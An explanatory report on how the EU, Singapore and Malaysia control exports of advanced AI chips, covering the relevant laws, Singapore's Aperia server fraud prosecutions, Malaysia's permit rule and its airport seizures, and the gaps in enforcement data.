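The Dutch rule is based on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821), which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons such as public security. The regulation binds exporters directly in all 27 member states. They need a license from their national authority to send anything on the EU list outside the EU.

For goods that aren't on the list, the duty depends on what the exporter knows. Article 4 covers weapons of mass destruction, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for weapons that someone has exported illegally. It creates three situations:

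| The exporter's position | What follows |
|---|---|
| The authority has informed it that the goods may be for such a use | It needs a license |
| It is aware that the goods are for such a use | It must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a license |
| It has grounds for suspicion | The regulation adds no duty, but a member state may require a license |

The first situation works like an American "is-informed" letter. The second is milder than the American rule, under which a seller with knowledge automatically needs a license. Under the third, two exporters with the same suspicions about the same Chinese buyer can have different duties because only one is in a country that has used the option.

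The EU's arms embargo on China raises a further difficulty because it comes from a political declaration that European leaders made in 1989 after the Tiananmen killings. The regulation defines an arms embargo as one imposed by a decision or common position of the Council (a different body), or by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council. Read literally, this definition excludes China, so an exporter who knows that an unlisted instrument is going to a Chinese military laboratory might have nothing to report under the military clause. A cautious exporter would ask its national authority, which can settle the matter for those goods.

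In 2019 the European Commission recommended that exporters set up internal compliance programs with seven elements, including commitment from senior managers, staff training, transaction screening and record-keeping. The recommendation is not binding. But the regulation requires a compliance program from any exporter that uses a "global" license, which covers many shipments to several buyers or countries, unless the authority considers a program unnecessary. A large exporter can therefore use the recommendation as a guide to what the authority will probably expect.

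The EU changed its chip controls substantially in November 2025. Until then, the Commission had mostly copied the controls agreed by Wassenaar and similar groups. The new list added quantum computers, more chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips that most Wassenaar members had wanted to control, though the group could not reach consensus. The Commission adopted the update on September 8 and it took effect on November 15, so firms had about two months to prepare. In April 2025 the Commission had also recommended that member states share planned national lists with each other before adopting them, but the recommendation is not binding. The Commission's period for evaluating the whole regulation opened in September 2026.

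Member states still enforce the regulation. It requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but each country sets its own. The usual maximum prison term for a deliberate violation is five years in Germany and six in the Netherlands. A 2024 directive set common minimum standards for punishing breaches of EU sanctions, but it does not cover an ordinary unlicensed export to China.

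The best-known recent case in the chip industry involved sanctions. In July 2025, a Rotterdam court sentenced a former engineer at ASML and the chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for sharing chip technology with Russia. There appears to be no comparable public conviction in the EU for sending AI chips to China.

### Singapore's advice on other countries' laws

Singapore's export law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, follows the multilateral lists and UN sanctions. When a member of parliament asked in February 2025 about Nvidia chips passing through the country, the second trade minister replied that the American chip controls were unilateral and that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce them. He added that the government still expected companies to take such controls into account if they applied to their business (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s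 approach to export controls*, 2025).

Violating American chip controls is therefore not in itself an offense in Singapore, though BIS can pursue a company there under the EAR. Some AI servers may need a Singaporean permit for another reason, such as their 64-bit performance. Breaching that requirement can lead to fines or prison, as the law firm Reed Smith explains in *Singapore targets businesses and individuals violating or circumventing other countries’ export controls*.

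On April 4, 2025, Singapore Customs and the trade ministry issued a *Joint Advisory* (2025) that "encouraged" firms to check their customers and end users, look for red flags such as abnormal shipping routes, and hire lawyers where necessary. The advisory does not list the chips concerned or specify how much checking is enough. It creates no duty to follow American rules, but it warns that Singapore will act against companies that use fraud or dishonesty to evade foreign controls "that they are subject to". Singapore Customs' later *Circular 09/2025* (2025) repeated the warning and gave misdeclaration as an example.

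In practice, an honest firm has to find out whether American law applies to it. This can be difficult for a small reseller, given how long BIS left its own rules unclear in 2025 and 2026. The law is much clearer for dishonest firms, because lying about a shipment was already a crime.

### The server fraud case

Singapore began enforcing that law before it issued the advisory. After an anonymous tip, police and customs officers raided 22 locations on February 26, 2025, and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three of them the next day. The prosecutors later told a court that the case involved transactions worth $390 million, according to The Star's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025).

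The charge was fraud by false representation, under section 424B of the Penal Code. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said at a press conference in March that servers from Dell and Super Micro, which he thought might contain Nvidia chips, had gone to companies in Singapore, then to Malaysia, and perhaps on to somewhere else (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). If someone in Singapore had lied about the final destination, that was an offense regardless of American law. The maximum sentence is 20 years, the same as for a criminal violation of US export controls.

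Shanmugam spoke mainly of false declarations to Singapore's own agencies, but the charges that followed concern false statements to suppliers. Chua (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that three executives of a group called Aperia allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus, between November 2023 and February 2025, that an Aperia company would be the end user. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them out.

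This approach works only if suppliers ask who the end user is. If a reseller in Singapore truthfully told Dell that the servers were going to a company in Shenzhen, Dell would refuse the order and Singapore would have no fraud to prosecute. If Dell never asked, there might be no false statement either. So American advice to get written assurances from buyers helps create the evidence for a criminal case under another country's law.

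The defendants might argue that the suppliers lost nothing because they were paid in full. Shanmugam described fraud as inducing someone to do what they otherwise would not have done. Under that description, fraud would not require a loss, but no court appears to have ruled on the point in this case.

The case has grown slowly. In July 2026, prosecutors added fraud and money laundering charges and also charged four companies. Police also barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei, allegedly used more than S$38 million in criminal proceeds to buy a house (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*).

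In November, prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. He was a director of one company and chief operating officer of another, which together allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were benefits of Aperia's fraud. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). These charges let prosecutors pursue a later buyer, somewhat as General Prohibition 10 lets BIS do, but they depend on a lie told in a sale and do not require a breach of export law.

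Five people and six companies now face charges. The first four people charged had not entered pleas as of July 2026, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026), and there appears to have been no verdict by early December. All the alleged false statements to suppliers predate the April 2025 advisory, so the case is not evidence of whether the advisory changed anyone's behavior.

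### What Singapore can and cannot see

Most of the chips Nvidia bills to Singapore never arrive there. Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, cites 2025 figures showing that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's global chip revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips were for use in the country. Singapore's customs officers can't inspect a server that goes straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, even if a Singaporean company signed the order.

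Police therefore depend on records from abroad. In *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the Ministry of Home Affairs complained that Super Micro had cooperated only to a limited extent with Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed, and that repeated requests to American authorities since July 2025 had produced little. The limited American help is a little surprising, since the United States has pressed Singapore to stop diversion, but American investigators may have been protecting their own criminal case.

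Cooperation in the other direction has been easier. Megaspeed agreed to the American inspection of June 2025, and after BIS imposed its new license requirement in November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help with further checks. Singapore still has no law against breaking the American controls as such, and its leaders have instead tried to keep the country's access to chips by promising cooperation.

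### Malaysia writes the American control into its own law

On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced a binding rule requiring a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 for all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of American origin. The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) reports that the requirement took effect immediately, so firms had no time to prepare.

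The ministry used section 12 of the act, a "catch-all" clause for goods that aren't on the national list. The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US-origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations* describes the measure as a way to close gaps while the government considered adding the chips to the list. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners lists the categories in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*. They include 3U090 and 4U090, which closely resemble the American 3A090 and 4A090.

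The 30 days mentioned in most accounts of the rule are the advance notice that an exporter must give the authorities, not time for firms to adapt. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners, the notice is due when the exporter knows or believes that the chips may be for a restricted activity. The ministry, however, said that all exports of these chips need a permit. A Malaysian cloud company that returns ten faulty servers to Taiwan for repair does not suspect a restricted activity, so it might think it need not give notice, but by the ministry's account it still needs a permit.

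The choice of section 12 may also make violations harder to prosecute. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, the section concerns goods that someone knows or reasonably believes may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. A defendant who had sent servers to a Chinese online retailer could argue that nobody believed they might contribute to such weapons. Adding the chips to the national list would remove that argument. As of November 2026, press reports still described only the permit requirement.

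Customs officers have used the rule. In June 2026, they seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, where the shipment had been declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On October 15, they intercepted another 30 there that had been declared as electric components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that these had come from one Asian country and were bound for another without the required permit. Officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June.

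The October servers were worth about $407,000 each, close to the price of a new machine with eight leading Nvidia chips. The June servers were worth less than half as much, so they were probably older or smaller. If all 102 servers had eight chips each, the two seizures stopped 816 chips, about 0.6 percent of CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024.

The seizures show that a permit requirement lets customs officers hold goods on the spot if the permit is missing. They didn't have to prove where the servers would end up or who had lied to Dell. But the false labels suggest that the smugglers never considered applying for a permit, and officers presumably found these shipments through inspection or a tip, not through the permit system.

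No conviction under the requirement appears in public reports. Police have been investigating alleged diversion since April 2025, before the requirement existed, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). After the October seizure, officials had called in a Malaysian firm to assist them but had announced no charges.

The permit covers only chips that leave the country. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that importers need no license and that data centers don't have to disclose their end users, although the industry estimates that about half of their capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia's contracts are stricter, requiring its cloud partners in Malaysia to provide some information about customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services.

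On November 13, three days before BIS's new rule went on display, bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled while lenders waited for clarity from Washington. One said that no lender would finance a company under American investigation. The prospect of an American rule had a more immediate effect on these borrowers than the Malaysian rule already in force.

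### Four systems compared

| | Legal duty on firms | Notice to firms | Penalties | Recorded chip cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar | None directly | Months of talks, then national legislation | None of its own | None possible against firms |
| European Union | License for listed goods; notify authorities of known forbidden uses | About two months for the 2025 list | Each country sets its own | A Dutch conviction over technology for Russia; no known AI chip conviction |
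| Singapore | No general duty to follow US controls, but fraud is a crime | Fraud law already in force; advisory in April 2025 | Up to 20 years for fraud | Five people and six companies charged; no known verdict |
| Malaysia | Permit for US-origin AI chips leaving the country | None; in force the same day | Prison or fines under the Strategic Trade Act | 102 servers seized in two reported operations; no known conviction |

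Singapore has brought the most serious charges of the four, although it has no rule against the conduct that concerns the US government. Malaysia has such a rule, which officers have so far used mainly to seize goods. Neither country's enforcement record is strong evidence of how many firms comply. Singapore's case began with an anonymous tip, and a country with better informants will appear less compliant than one that detects no violations.

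The most useful missing figure is the number of permits Malaysia has granted and refused. A few hundred applications would suggest that ordinary traders had learned about the rule and were following it, while almost none would suggest that they had stopped exporting the chips or were ignoring the rule. There is no good public count of AI chip violations by EU member state, so it is impossible to tell a strict country with compliant exporters from a lax one that doesn't look for violations. The Dutch government doesn't publish its decisions on individual ASML machines, and a request that the company quietly accepted would leave no public record unless someone told a reporter.
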